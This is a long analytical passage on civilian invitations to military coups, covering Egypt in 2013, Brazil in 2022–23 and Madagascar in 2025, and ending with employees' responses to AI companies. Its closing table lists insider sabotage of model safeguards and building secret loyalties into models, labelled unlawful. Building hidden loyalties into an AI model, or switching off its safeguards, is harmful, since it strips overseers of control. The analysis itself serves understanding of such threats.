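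Anutin dissolved parliament in December and called an election for 8 February 2026. Days before the vote, an audio clip spread online in which someone who sounded like a political figure said there would be a coup if the opposition People's Party formed a government. Major General Winthai, the army spokesman who had denied Suthep's story twelve years earlier, said the clip did not reflect the army's position and that army units would stay out of politics, according to The Nation's *Army flatly denies coup threat in viral audio* (2026).

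The People's Party did not get to test that assurance. Anutin's party, Bhumjaithai, won 193 seats and Thaksin's Pheu Thai won 74, according to Thai Examiner's *National flag coalition suggested* (2026). Anutin was considering a coalition with Pheu Thai. People protested over voting errors in several parts of the country, and he told the police to keep order "gently".

Student groups plan to rally at Bangkok's Democracy Monument on 20 November 2026 to demand Anutin's removal, according to The Straits Times' *Thai Gen Z activists revive three-finger protest movement to oust PM Anutin*. They also want political reform and an amnesty for people prosecuted for insulting the monarchy, so they are unlikely to ally with the generals.

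## Was the crowd a cause or a cover? Egypt in 2013

The claim that a Thai protest leader and a general planned a coup together depends mainly on what the protest leader told his donors. There is much more evidence from Egypt. On 30 June 2013 huge crowds demanded that President Mohamed Morsi leave office, and three days later the army removed him. Police officers, activists and politicians have since described months of contact between the security forces and Morsi's opponents, though many of them spoke anonymously.

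Morsi belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, Egypt's oldest Islamist movement, and had won the presidency in June 2012 with just under 52% of the vote. That November he barred the courts from reviewing his decrees until voters approved a new constitution. Opposition parties united against him in the National Salvation Front, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the UN nuclear agency. Some of their new allies had served Hosni Mubarak, the dictator whom the army had removed in 2011. These allies brought money and influence over the bureaucracy but lacked the opposition's popular credibility.

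### From a petition to an ultimatum

On 15 April 2013 a few friends met in a Cairo coffee shop to plan a petition against Morsi, according to The Guardian's *Mohamed Morsi's downfall determined by coffee shop rebels rather than army* (2013). They called their movement Tamarod, Arabic for "rebellion". The petition demanded an early presidential election, and Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that Tamarod claimed 2 million signatures in its first ten days. By the end of June it claimed 22 million. Tamarod called a mass protest for 30 June, the first anniversary of Morsi's inauguration.

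A week before the protest, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the defence minister and army chief, gave Morsi and his opponents seven days to settle their differences, so the deadline fell on the day of the protest. On 1 July, with crowds still in the streets, he gave Morsi another 48 hours. The army denied that it was planning a coup.

KQED (2013) reported that on 3 July Sisi met ElBaradei, the head of the Al-Azhar mosque, the Coptic pope, and Salafi (ultraconservative Muslim) and youth representatives. The Brotherhood refused to attend. Atlantic Council's *Egypt's Military Council Holds Crisis Meeting As Army Secures Key Institutions* quoted an opposition source who said before the meeting that ElBaradei would urge the army to intervene. This was an invitation, but it came two days after the ultimatum.

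The civilians did influence the terms. Mahmoud Badr, Tamarod's 28-year-old spokesman, said Sisi suggested that Morsi call a referendum on his own rule. Badr said he told Sisi the protesters would accept only an early election. The story flatters Badr, but a senior military source confirmed it in *The Egyptian Rebel Who "Owns" Tahrir Square*, a Reuters profile published by Gulf Business.

That evening Sisi announced on television, with ElBaradei and the religious leaders present, that the head of the Constitutional Court would run the country until a new presidential election. He also suspended the constitution. Morsi called it "a full military coup", according to RFE/RL (2013).

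### Counting signatures and marchers

Nobody independently checked the 22 million signatures, although Tamarod invited the United Nations to do so. A dissident group within the movement put the total at 8.5 million, and a rival petition supporting Morsi claimed 11 million. Some people signed rather casually. One woman told The New Arab that she had signed in place of tipping a delivery man, though she disliked the Brotherhood (*Tamarod leaves legacy of regret in Egypt*).

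The claims about the number of marchers were even larger. BBC's *Counting crowds* (2013) traced the figure of 14 million to an unnamed military source quoted by Reuters. Others claimed 17, 30 or 33 million. Sameh Seif el-Yazal, a retired general, gave the highest figure on CNN on the night of the coup. Egypt had about 80 million people, a fifth of them under ten, so 33 million would have been about half of everyone aged ten or over.

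A crowd's size can be estimated by multiplying the area it covers by the number of people per square metre. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, developed the method in the 1960s while watching protests from his office window. Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* gives his rule of thumb as one person per square metre in a light crowd, two in a dense one and four in a very packed one. According to the blog Al-Darb (2013), Cairo's Tahrir Square covers 53,000 square metres and the approach across the nearby Nile bridge another 13,000. Those figures give the following crowd sizes:

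| People per square metre | Square only | Square and bridge approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 106,000 | 132,000 |
| 4 | 212,000 | 264,000 |

CounterPunch's *On Those Protest Numbers in Egypt* (2013) calculated a crowd of 264,140 by assuming 4.7 people per square metre, the maximum density allowed at British sporting events, over a slightly smaller area. It called this figure very liberal because crowds thin out toward the edges. Clark McPhail, a sociologist who studies crowds, estimated that about 200,000 people joined the largest protest in and around the square. That works out to three people per square metre over the larger area, where a crowd of a million would have required fifteen.

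A single photograph misses people who have left or not yet arrived. If the square stayed full for twelve hours and each person stayed for four, total attendance would have been three times the number in any one photograph. But even with that turnover, 14 million protesters standing four to a square metre would have filled about 18 spaces the size of Tahrir and its bridge approach.

In *How Egypt's generals used street protests to stage a coup*, the political scientist Neil Ketchley used Egyptian news reports to count more than 140 protests on 30 June. The reported crowd sizes added up to a little over 1 million people. The figure is rough, because news reports can miss small protests and exaggerate large ones, but it is far more plausible than 14 million.

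A million people was still twenty times the 50,000 that Koehler and Albrecht require for an uprising that could threaten a regime, and enough to show the generals that Morsi was in trouble. Higher figures, such as 14 million, were more useful for claiming a mandate, because about 13 million people had voted for Morsi.

### Help from the police and the army

In the months before the coup, Egypt's top generals regularly met opposition leaders, often at the Navy Officers' Club beside the Nile, according to The Wall Street Journal's *In Egypt, the 'Deep State' Rises Again* (2013). Ahmed Samih, who was close to several of the politicians who attended, said the politicians asked whether the army would side with them as it had against Mubarak, and the generals replied that it would if enough people came into the streets. Activists close to ElBaradei and US officials described the meetings similarly.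 The army's spokesman acknowledged only "a process of getting to know people" the military had previously had little contact with.

The police were involved more directly. Egypt Independent's *The real force behind Egypt's 'revolution of the state'*, a Reuters investigation from October 2013, drew on dozens of interviews. Four Interior Ministry sources said intelligence officials had sought out young activists unhappy with Morsi and advised them to protest. Tamarod began its petition six weeks later, and police officers signed it, helped collect signatures and joined the protests.

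The police had their own reasons to want Morsi gone. They blamed the Brotherhood for prison breaks during the 2011 uprising, including one that freed Morsi, and they feared he would restructure the Interior Ministry. From early 2013, ministry officials met army officers over lunches and dinners and argued that the Brotherhood threatened national security.

These sources spoke after the coup, when the police were popular and had a strong motive to claim credit for it, much as Suthep did in Thailand. But they also said that the activists they had advised did not include Tamarod's leaders, which they would be unlikely to say if they were inventing a plot.

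Tamarod's founders contradict one another about the movement's contact with the military before the coup. Badr said in July 2013 that the first contact was a phone call on the day of the coup. Another founder, Moheb Doss, said in BuzzFeed's *How Egypt's Rebel Movement Helped Pave The Way For A Sisi Presidency* (2014) that Badr and two colleagues had been meeting Sisi and Interior Ministry officials for weeks before the protests and "took orders from others". The three declined to comment. Doss had broken with them and regretted the outcome, so he had a motive to blame them. But another activist told Reuters within weeks of the coup that she had resigned three days before the protest because she thought the secret police and Mubarak's supporters were infiltrating the movement.

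The clearest evidence is the police's open refusal to protect Brotherhood offices. Ketchley counted more than 40 attacks on these offices between 18 June and 3 July. When the Brotherhood asked for protection, the interior minister publicly declined. In the city of Zagazig on 27 June, gunmen shot seven people defending a Brotherhood office, killing one. A neighbour who opposed the Brotherhood told The Wall Street Journal that he and others had phoned the police many times that night and nobody came. This showed everyone that the president could no longer count on the police, though it doesn't establish that they organized the attacks.

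### The recordings about Emirati money

In March 2015 Mekameleen, an Islamist television channel based in Istanbul, broadcast recordings that seemed to show the United Arab Emirates paying for the protests. In one call, a man alleged to be General Abbas Kamel, Sisi's office manager, asked the military chief of staff for 200,000 from "Tamarod's account" and mentioned a part of the money that the Emirates had transferred. If he meant Egyptian pounds, the sum was only about $30,000.

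The New York Times could not authenticate the recordings it described in *Recordings Suggest Emirates and Egyptian Military Pushed Ousting of Morsi* (2015), and Egyptian officials called them fabrications. A British forensics laboratory, JP French Associates, authenticated some earlier leaks from the same period, according to The New Arab's *Egypt spy leak reveals army role in suppressing revolution*. That makes the later leaks somewhat more believable, but the reported finding did not cover the Tamarod call.

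The recording's date matters as much as its authenticity. Middle East Eye's *Leaks from Sisi's office allege far-reaching UAE 'interference' in Egypt* dates the call to 21 January 2014, more than six months after the coup. The blogger El Amrani, in *Recordings Suggest Emirates and Egyptian Military Pushed Ousting of Morsi*, pointed out that if the call was made in 2014, the money may have reached Tamarod only after Morsi fell. In that case, a genuine recording would show that the army handled Tamarod's money, but not that the money had paid for the June protests. Ketchley treats the leak as more conclusive than that.

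The New York Times' *The White House and the Strongman* (2018) reports that American officials later concluded the Emirates had covertly funded protests against Morsi. The article doesn't give the amount or explain how the officials reached that conclusion.

### The anger was real

The security services did not invent the opposition to Morsi. About 48% of voters had chosen his opponent, and more than two-thirds of the electorate stayed away from the referendum on his constitution, according to MERIP's *Rays of Hope in Egypt* (2013). Some of those who stayed away were probably apathetic, but Morsi had clearly failed to unite the country behind the constitution. The police were torturing and killing people at nearly the same rate as under Mubarak. The economy was in poor shape, and fuel and food ran short in June. The military had a large stake in the fuel business, and some reports suggested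 that it and Mubarak's supporters had helped create the fuel shortage.

Egyptians had also protested throughout Morsi's year in office, an average of 38.6 times a day, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. Not all of these protests would have been against him, but their frequency suggests that Tamarod found many people already willing to march.

Ketchley compared protest turnout across regions and found it was higher where voters had favoured Morsi's rivals in the first round of the 2012 election. He takes this as modest evidence that Morsi's own voters had not turned against him. Some of them had, including Badr, and regional totals can't show how many. The pattern suggests that the protesters came largely from the half of the country that had never wanted Morsi.

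Not everyone who wanted Morsi removed wanted the army in power. The petition asked for an election. Yasmine Taltawy, a member of Tamarod, believed the army would help hold elections and then step aside, and she recalled fighting with a cousin who called the takeover a coup.

### Could a sponsored crowd still cause the coup?

The police and the army were separate institutions, and in the Reuters account the police spent months trying to persuade the generals. A crowd that the police had helped assemble could still have changed the generals' minds, so it could have been a cover for the police and also a cause of the army's action.

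Sponsorship makes a crowd less informative to anyone who knows about it. In the earlier example of two officers, seeing a large protest raised an officer's estimate of the chance that the regime was weak from 30% to about 56%. Suppose that sponsors can produce a large protest 90% of the time under a weak regime and 70% of the time under a strong one. An officer who knows this should put the chance of weakness at only 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. That is below the 50% he needs to join, even if his colleague is certain to join too. An officer who thinks the crowd is spontaneous will still put the chance at 56%. Plotters who help to organize a protest therefore have a reason to hide their role from other officers.

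Egypt's top commanders could meet and ask what their colleagues thought, so they probably didn't need the crowd to find out. But they had to worry about how other people would react. An army colonel told Reuters that in late 2012 the officers had understood that Morsi "was an elected leader" and would be hard to defy. The army also received $1.3 billion a year from the United States, and US law required cutting off aid to a military that overthrew an elected leader. After the coup, Secretary of State John Kerry argued in the White House that Sisi had merely bowed to the public will. President Obama avoided the requirement to cut off aid by deciding not to rule on whether it was a coup.

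If the generals really would have held back without a large crowd, as they told the politicians at the club, then the crowd was a cause of the coup even though they had encouraged it. If they would have acted anyway, it was cover. The choice depends on what they had decided before 30 June:

| When | What reportedly happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Sisi began planning a coup | An unnamed official who worked for Morsi |
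| February 2013 | Sisi told Morsi that his project was finished | Sisi, eight months later |
| April | The army drew up a plan to take charge of security if street violence got out of control | Unnamed Egyptian officials |
| April | The US ambassador warned that a coup was likely within months | An unnamed US official, years later |
| Mid-June | Tamarod received practical help from across the Interior Ministry | An unnamed ministry official |
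| 23 June | Western ambassadors told the Brotherhood that it was over | A Brotherhood spokesman |

Most of these accounts come from people who were unnamed or had a stake in the story. *Source Of Egypt's Coup*, an Associated Press investigation published by Talking Points Memo, reports the April plan, which could have been ordinary preparation for unrest. The army's response when Morsi's aides looked for sympathetic commanders, in the days after Sisi's first deadline, is more telling. According to The Independent, it ordered its units not to talk to the palace and sent elite troops to those the aides had contacted. An army only waiting to see how many people marched would have had less reason to do this.

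Overall, the reports suggest that the generals were preparing to remove Morsi before 30 June and wanted a large crowd to make his removal acceptable. They don't show what the generals would have done if only a few thousand people had come. Dated orders to move troops against the president whatever the turnout would suggest the crowd was a cover, while minutes of a 30 June meeting at which reluctant commanders changed their minds would suggest it was a cause. Bank records could show when the Emirati money arrived. Tamarod's early growth also needs explaining, because it was claiming millions of signatures weeks before the date the ministry official gave for widespread help.

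Singh's claim that popular support appears only after a coup succeeds doesn't fit these crowds, which gathered before the coup, though it fits what happened next better.

### What became of the coalition

The civilians' influence peaked on the day of the coup. Tamarod's leaders cheered when the interim president's office phoned to say that ElBaradei would be prime minister, but conservative Islamists in the coalition objected, and he became vice-president instead.

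In late July Sisi asked Egyptians to fill the streets that Friday and give the army a mandate to suppress the violence that had followed the coup. That violence had already killed about 170 people, according to *A Faustian Pact* (Cook, 2013). Sisi's request reversed the roles of June, when civilians had asked the army to act. *Egypt links 15-18 August 2013* (El Amrani, 2013) notes that ElBaradei wanted to resign after police killed Morsi's supporters in Cairo in July, but Kerry persuaded him to stay.

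On 14 August police stormed the protest camp that Morsi's supporters had set up around Cairo's Rabaa al-Adawiya mosque. The civilian cabinet had planned for warnings and water cannon, but the police ignored the plan and used tear gas, bullets and bulldozers. According to the 2018 New York Times article, as many as a thousand people were killed that day, and Human Rights Watch considered it the largest single-day massacre in recent history. ElBaradei resigned the same day. The National Salvation Front, the alliance he had led, saluted the police and the army.

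The police soon also turned on liberal, leftist, feminist and Christian organizers. A new law restricted protest, and Hamzawy (2017) describes in *Legislating Authoritarianism* how the regime used such laws to entrench repression. Sisi won the 2014 presidential election with more than 95% of the vote. The Carnegie Endowment counted an average of 107.5 protests a day between the coup and the protest law, and 29.1 a day from his inauguration in June 2014 to the end of 2015. Even if Sisi had stayed out of politics as he promised, the coup would have failed Varol's test for a democratic coup because it removed an elected president.

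Some of Tamarod's leaders later joined a pro-Sisi electoral list headed by el-Yazal, the general who had counted 33 million marchers. In October 2013 a mob in a Cairo café attacked one founder, Hassan Shahin, over rumours that the movement's backers had paid its leaders. Doss left the movement and by 2014 was struggling to start another. Taltawy, who had argued with her cousin on the night of the coup, hung a poster of Sisi above the cash register in her clothes shop and told BuzzFeed it was important "to be seen as supporting the correct side".

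## Why some invitations are refused: Brazil in 2022–23 and Madagascar in 2025

Egypt's generals told opposition politicians that the army would side with them if enough people came into the streets. At the end of 2022, crowds camped outside Brazilian barracks for weeks to ask for a coup. The sitting president was on their side, but the army refused. In Madagascar in 2025, people marched against water and power cuts and soldiers joined them. About three weeks after the first march, a colonel had become president.

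### The camps and Article 142

Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain, narrowly lost Brazil's October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva but remained president until the end of December. He never conceded. His party asked the electoral court to annul the result, and the court's president, Alexandre de Moraes, fined the party 22.9 million reais for bringing the case in bad faith (La Nación, *Reunión de emergencia, un guion descartado y el miedo a ser arrestado*). Supporters set up camps outside army bases, including the headquarters in Brasília. Shortly before Christmas, extremists turned to violence to demand immediate military intervention (Continentino and Figueiredo 2026, *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas*).

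While Bolsonaro was still in office, his supporters invited the army to join a self-coup. After Lula became president on 1 January 2023, they asked soldiers to remove a sitting president.

Bolsonaro's supporters claimed that Article 142 of the constitution allowed soldiers to step in against the Supreme Court. Under the article, which Congresso em Foco (2024) reprints, the armed forces defend the country, guarantee the constitutional powers (the presidency, Congress and the courts) and, "on the initiative of any of these", protect law and order. Stepan had described the army's role as arbiter as an unwritten norm, but Bolsonaro's supporters treated it as a written power.

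Continentino and Figueiredo report that the deputy who drafted the article in 1987 admitted working with three army colonels, and that the military successfully lobbied to keep the phrase about law and order. But Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who also shaped the article and later became president, said at the time that he wanted to take the moderating role away from the armed forces, which had always liked having it.

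In April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that Article 142 does not let the military arbitrate. Justice Flávio Dino wrote that Brazil has no "military power", because the constitution gives power only to the three civil branches. He also proposed sending the ruling to every military unit, since misinformation had reached some members of the armed forces, according to the news site Brasil de Fato. The ruling came too late to influence the commanders of 2022, though another justice had dismissed the same argument in 2020. Continentino and Figueiredo doubt that a court ruling offers much protection, because misreadings of the constitution did not stop earlier Brazilian coups.

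### The commanders' answer

Bolsonaro also approached military commanders privately. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, testified that he had discussed emergency measures with them after the election and that they had refused to take part. Baptista Júnior also testified that the navy commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered Bolsonaro his troops. Garnier denied it, but the Supreme Court convicted him and sentenced him to 24 years (Correio Braziliense, 2025).

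Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior had good reason to describe their refusals as firm, because agreeing would have been a crime. But the army never moved, which is consistent with their accounts. Garnier's support was of little use without the army, which has far more troops than the navy.

Some other senior officers wanted to keep Bolsonaro in power. Three generals, Walter Braga Netto, Augusto Heleno and Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, were convicted alongside him and Garnier. They had all held posts in his government, but none of them commanded troops when Bolsonaro lost the election. They had the disposition to support a coup, but the man with most of the ability to carry one out refused.

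In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024), the political scientist Sharan Grewal offers an explanation for the refusal. Grewal argues that powerful, politicized armies are the most likely to stage their own coups, while weak, apolitical ones are the most likely to support a president's. A neglected army has more to gain from a president's favors, and it may be so used to obeying civilians that refusing an order feels like meddling in politics. Before President Kais Saied of Tunisia closed parliament in 2021, he had given the long-marginalized army some influence for the first time, including by making a military doctor a minister, and the soldiers obeyed him. Brazil's army had less to gain and was used to making its own political judgments.

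Grewal's theory can't explain why commanders from the same armed forces gave different answers. He also mentions a second cause, American pressure, which he says was "reportedly" decisive in convincing the generals not to back Bolsonaro. This is hard to check because generals are unlikely to admit that a foreign government determined their decision.

### The attack of 8 January and the trials

A week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. Others stayed in the camp at army headquarters, according to Jornal Panorama Minas. Most Supreme Court justices later accepted that the rioters had meant to bring down the elected government by asking for military intervention, Itabira Online reports.

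The rioters may have hoped to create disorder that only the army could end, much as the Thai protesters did in 2014. Lula put the capital's police under federal control instead of sending in troops, so he avoided giving the army the law-and-order role in Article 142, the passage that people demanding a coup relied on.

*Atos antidemocráticos* (2024), a tally by the federal prosecution service (MPF), records 1,644 people charged over the attack and the camps by September 2024: 1,193 for incitement, 391 for carrying out the attack and 60 for financing it. It also records 220 convictions, with sentences of 3 to 17 years.

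The court tried the alleged leaders separately. On 11 September 2025 it convicted Bolsonaro and seven allies of crimes including an attempted coup, and sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months. According to International IDEA's *Former President Jair Bolsonaro and allies are convicted for coup attempt* (2025), Brazil had never before convicted a leader for trying to disrupt democracy, despite its long history of coups. Moraes, who also led this case, found that Bolsonaro had headed the group with ample help from members of the government and armed forces (Patriolino, Strickland and Bernardes, 2025). Four of the five justices voted to convict (Moraes, 2025). Luiz Fux dissented, although he had led the court in rejecting the military's supposed power to arbitrate. In December 2025 the panel convicted five more people, including a retired general and the former head of the highway police,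 and acquitted one, according to Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025).

Those sentences may be reduced. In April 2026 Congress overrode Lula's veto of a law that stops judges from adding together the penalties for an attempted coup and an attempt to abolish democracy when the two happen together. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms* (2026), the law also cuts penalties by one to two thirds for people who acted as part of a crowd, unless they led or financed the crime. That would make it less risky to join such a crowd, though not to organize one.

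Moraes suspended the law for the 8 January convicts in May, a day after it came into force. On 4 December 2026 the full court began voting on whether it is constitutional. The first two justices supported it (Petrov, 2026, *Two Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Cuts*), and the others had until 15 December to vote. Besides Bolsonaro, more than 450 jailed rioters could benefit (ABC News, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence*). Bolsonaro is serving his sentence at home because of poor health. His lawyers have asked the court a second time to annul his conviction, and the prosecutor-general opposes the request (Tarde, *Jair Bolsonaro sofre nova derrota na tentativa de anular condenação*).

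### Soldiers join the crowd in Antananarivo

The protests in Madagascar began on 25 September 2025. The arrest of two city councillors who had gone to request permission to demonstrate set off the first gatherings, according to *Quand la rupture populaire devient une trajectoire de pouvoir* (2026), an opinion article in Madagascar-Tribune. Repression then turned complaints about water and electricity into a revolt against President Andry Rajoelina. The movement had no central leadership, which made it hard to suppress but left it without a plan for what came next. By 29 September the United Nations had counted at least 22 dead, a figure the government disputed. Security forces killed some of them, and others died in violence by gangs and looters, according to The Standard's *A year after military power grab, Madagascar awaits change*.

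On 11 October soldiers from Capsat, an army unit that had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, went over to the protesters. The next day Capsat declared that it had taken control of the whole army (Afriquinfos, *Un an jour pour jour sans Andry Rajoelina*, 2026), and Rajoelina left the country on a French military plane. Parliament impeached him on 14 October. Capsat's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced the same day that the military was taking power, and the High Constitutional Court invited him to act as head of state. He took the oath on 17 October.

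The protesters had demanded running water, electricity and then Rajoelina's resignation, none of which required military rule. Many were delighted when the soldiers joined them, but Capsat had already changed sides by then, so their welcome seems to have helped consolidate the coup more than instigate it. Unlike the protesters in Brazil, who asked for a coup and didn't get one, they had not clearly asked for the coup they got.

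Some of those who marched now regret the result. In April 2026 activists called a march over the slow pace of reform, and the authorities jailed six of them. Herizo Andriamanantena, a leading figure in the movement who spent 13 days in custody, told AFP that the government had accused them of contact with people planning another coup. Another of the six said his captors had beaten him and put guns in the activists' mouths. The activist Felana Andriatahina called the arrests a betrayal and said, "It's thanks to us taking to the streets... that they're in power today" (Africanews, *Madagascar’s Gen Z protesters mark one year since Rajoelina’s fall*, 2026).

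Others are more patient. One faction has declared support for Randrianirina, and an association of families who lost relatives in the protests told Africanews (*Madagascar : après avoir ouvert la voie à un nouveau régime*, 2026) that water and power cuts had perhaps become less frequent. Mihary Rakotondravelo, whose group sits on committees preparing a new constitution, told AFP that his power had gone out just before the interview. The movement also welcomed a court's decision in September to sentence a former security chief to ten years' hard labour for his part in the 2025 crackdown.

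The government has promised a referendum on the constitution and a presidential election in late 2027. It published that timetable after the regional bloc SADC called in August 2026 for a return to constitutional rule. allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026) judges that the new rulers have not yet delivered the political "refoundation" they promised.

### What separated the two armies

| | Brazil, 2022–23 | Madagascar, 2025 |
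|---|---|---|
| Agreement within the military | Army and air force commanders refused; the court found that the navy's had agreed | One unit rebelled and the rest of the army let it take over |
| Who protested | Supporters of the candidate who had just lost | Mostly young, educated city dwellers, over problems that many people shared |
| Legal cover | A disputed reading of the constitution, before any coup | Impeachment and court approval, after the rebellion began |
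| Foreign governments | American pressure against a coup, reportedly decisive | France flew the president out; regional pressure came later |
| If soldiers did nothing | Lula would take office on schedule | The president would stay, and the protests would probably continue |

Brazil's commanders could ask each other what they thought, so they didn't need to infer it from the camps. In Madagascar, Capsat acted first and announced that the whole army was under its control, which is roughly what Singh advises plotters to do. Once Rajoelina fled, other officers had little reason to fight for him.

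The breadth of the protests is harder to compare. Nearly half of Brazil's voters had chosen Bolsonaro, so his supporters may well have outnumbered Madagascar's protesters as a share of the population. But slightly more people had voted for Lula, and they could have held mass protests to defend the result. In Madagascar, Rajoelina's supporters did not turn out in large numbers to bring him back.

Legal arguments seem to have mattered less. Bolsonaro's camp had a constitutional theory and a draft decree for a state of defence, an emergency measure, but neither won over the army. In Madagascar, Capsat rebelled before parliament or the court had acted, so their approval can't explain the rebellion, though it may have helped Randrianirina stay in power. The African Union suspended Madagascar despite their approval.

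The risks of a failed coup may have differed less between the two countries at the time than they seem to now. Bolsonaro's sentence makes a coup seem very risky, but in December 2022 no Brazilian leader had ever received a sentence like it. Randrianirina knew the risk better, having been imprisoned under Rajoelina's government on accusations of inciting a mutiny. But in October 2025 Rajoelina fled within a day, which removed much of the danger.

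Brazil's October 2026 election gives some idea of what the trials changed. Lula narrowly beat Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). On election night an adviser warned Flávio that the last person to talk about electoral fraud had ended up in jail, La Nación reports. Flávio contested the result anyway, but he soon left for the United States.

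Officers who spoke anonymously for Estado de Minas' *Fuga de Flávio Bolsonaro aos EUA após derrota* (2026) condemned Flávio's departure, and one compared him to a commander abandoning his troops. Most people in military circles had still voted for him, so they had not come to support Lula. In Fellet's *Bolsonarismo se fortaleceu tanto que não precisa mais dos militares* (2026), the political scientist João Roberto Martins Filho credits Lula's government with returning the military to barracks. Fear of prison may have helped, but Flávio also had less to offer than his father, who was still president when he approached the commanders.

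### Which explanations fit

Brazil fits Singh's view that coups depend mainly on what happens inside the army. Weeks of public appeals achieved nothing once the army's commander had said no. If American pressure was decisive, however, that would count against a purely internal explanation.

Kinney's theory of recruitment explains why Bolsonaro's supporters sought out officers better than it explains why the officers refused. Brazil's politicians were bitterly divided, and Bolsonaro's supporters believed the voting system was rigged against them, so both of Kinney's conditions for seeking out officers were present, at least in their minds. They also had more to offer than most factions, including a president who could appoint and dismiss commanders. They still failed because the officers whose support they needed didn't want what they were offering.

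The signaling view fits Madagascar better. Soldiers changed sides after more than two weeks of protest had shown how weak the government was. But Randrianirina already had his own reasons to oppose Rajoelina, and soldiers live with the same power cuts as everyone else, so a sceptic could argue that the protests only gave them an occasion to rebel.

Bolsonaro had no popular mandate, since voters had just chosen Lula. The protesters in Madagascar clearly wanted Rajoelina gone, which gave the soldiers some claim to have acted for them. That claim doesn't extend to two years of military rule, and it weakens each time the government jails people who took part in the protests. Even so, Randrianirina seems wary of losing public support. His government has subsidized fuel to hold down prices, apparently at the cost of $180 million in blocked loans from the International Monetary Fund.

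### The invitations that lists of coups leave out

Brazil would not appear in a list of successful coups. It probably wouldn't appear in Powell and Thyne's list of attempts either, because their rules exclude self-coups and the rioters of 8 January were mostly civilians outside the state. Anyone who studied only coups would therefore miss one of the best-documented invitations of recent years. Ben Hammou's count also omits the case, though his Baker Institute essay mentions it as a failed attempt to instigate a coup.

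Leaving out refusals can make invitations look far more powerful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that armies face 1,000 political crises and stage successful coups in 20 of them. Civilians had invited 16 of the 20 coups, or 80%. How much the invitations mattered depends on how many of the other crises also had one:

| | Civilians invite a coup in 400 crises | Civilians invite a coup in 800 crises |
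|---|---|---|
| Coups after an invitation | 16 of 400 (4%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Coups without an invitation | 4 of 600 (0.7%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Risk with an invitation, compared with none | Six times as high | The same |

Both columns have the same list of 20 coups, 80% of which followed an invitation. A researcher who had only that list might conclude that invitations are powerful, but in the second column they make no difference. In the first column they might matter, though officers still ignore 96% of them. Even the sixfold difference there could be misleading, because politicians probably prefer to approach officers who already seem willing.

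Refusals are hard to count because many leave no record. A politician whom a general turns down in private has reason to keep quiet, and so does a general who listened and didn't report him. Bolsonaro's private approach to Brazil's commanders became public because police investigated it and the commanders testified. Without that investigation, researchers would know about the camps but little about what he asked the commanders to do.

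Brazil and Madagascar alone cannot show which differences matter. They differ in at least five ways that could explain the outcome, and also in wealth, in the history of their armies and in whether the president asked for help or was removed by soldiers. Any one of these differences, or several together, could have been decisive.

Comparing Brazil with similar cases would help more. Grewal names Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001 and Peru in 2022 as other countries where the army refused to back a president's self-coup, and Tunisia in 2021 as one where it agreed. A sitting president wanted the army's help in all of these cases, as in Brazil, so comparing them avoids one of the largest differences between Brazil and Madagascar.

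## What outsiders have asked of AI company staff so far

Unlike the evidence about Bolsonaro's private approach to Brazil's commanders, the evidence about AI companies comes mostly from open letters, court filings and civil trial testimony. These sources are more likely to capture open requests than private ones. In most of the AI company cases, employees made the requests. Outsiders offered them jobs, helped organize a petition or demonstrated outside their offices.

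### From petitions to seizing control

Employees who object to what their company or government is doing can leave the decision with those in charge or take it from them. The table starts with the mildest response, and its last column describes the usual position in the United States.

| Action | What the employee does | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Asks managers or officials to change course | Yes |
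| Resignation | Leaves, or threatens to leave | Yes |
| Protected disclosure | Reports a danger or violation to someone the law names | Yes |
| Leak | Gives confidential material to outsiders | Usually a breach of contract, sometimes a crime |
| Sabotage | Damages a model or switches off a safeguard | No |
| Seizure of control | Takes over a model, or builds a secret loyalty into it | No |

Employees can also go to court. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a legal argument from people who are not parties to a case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

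In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Six of them signed anonymously, The Hill reported.

California has since given some of these employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may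 not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them from doing so.

The act doesn't list journalists or campaign groups among those an employee can report to, and it doesn't cover most engineers. An older California law protects employees generally when they report suspected legal violations to a government agency, though it is less useful to someone worried about a dangerous but legal model.

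### The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them (O'Brien, 2023). They had relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's account of testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

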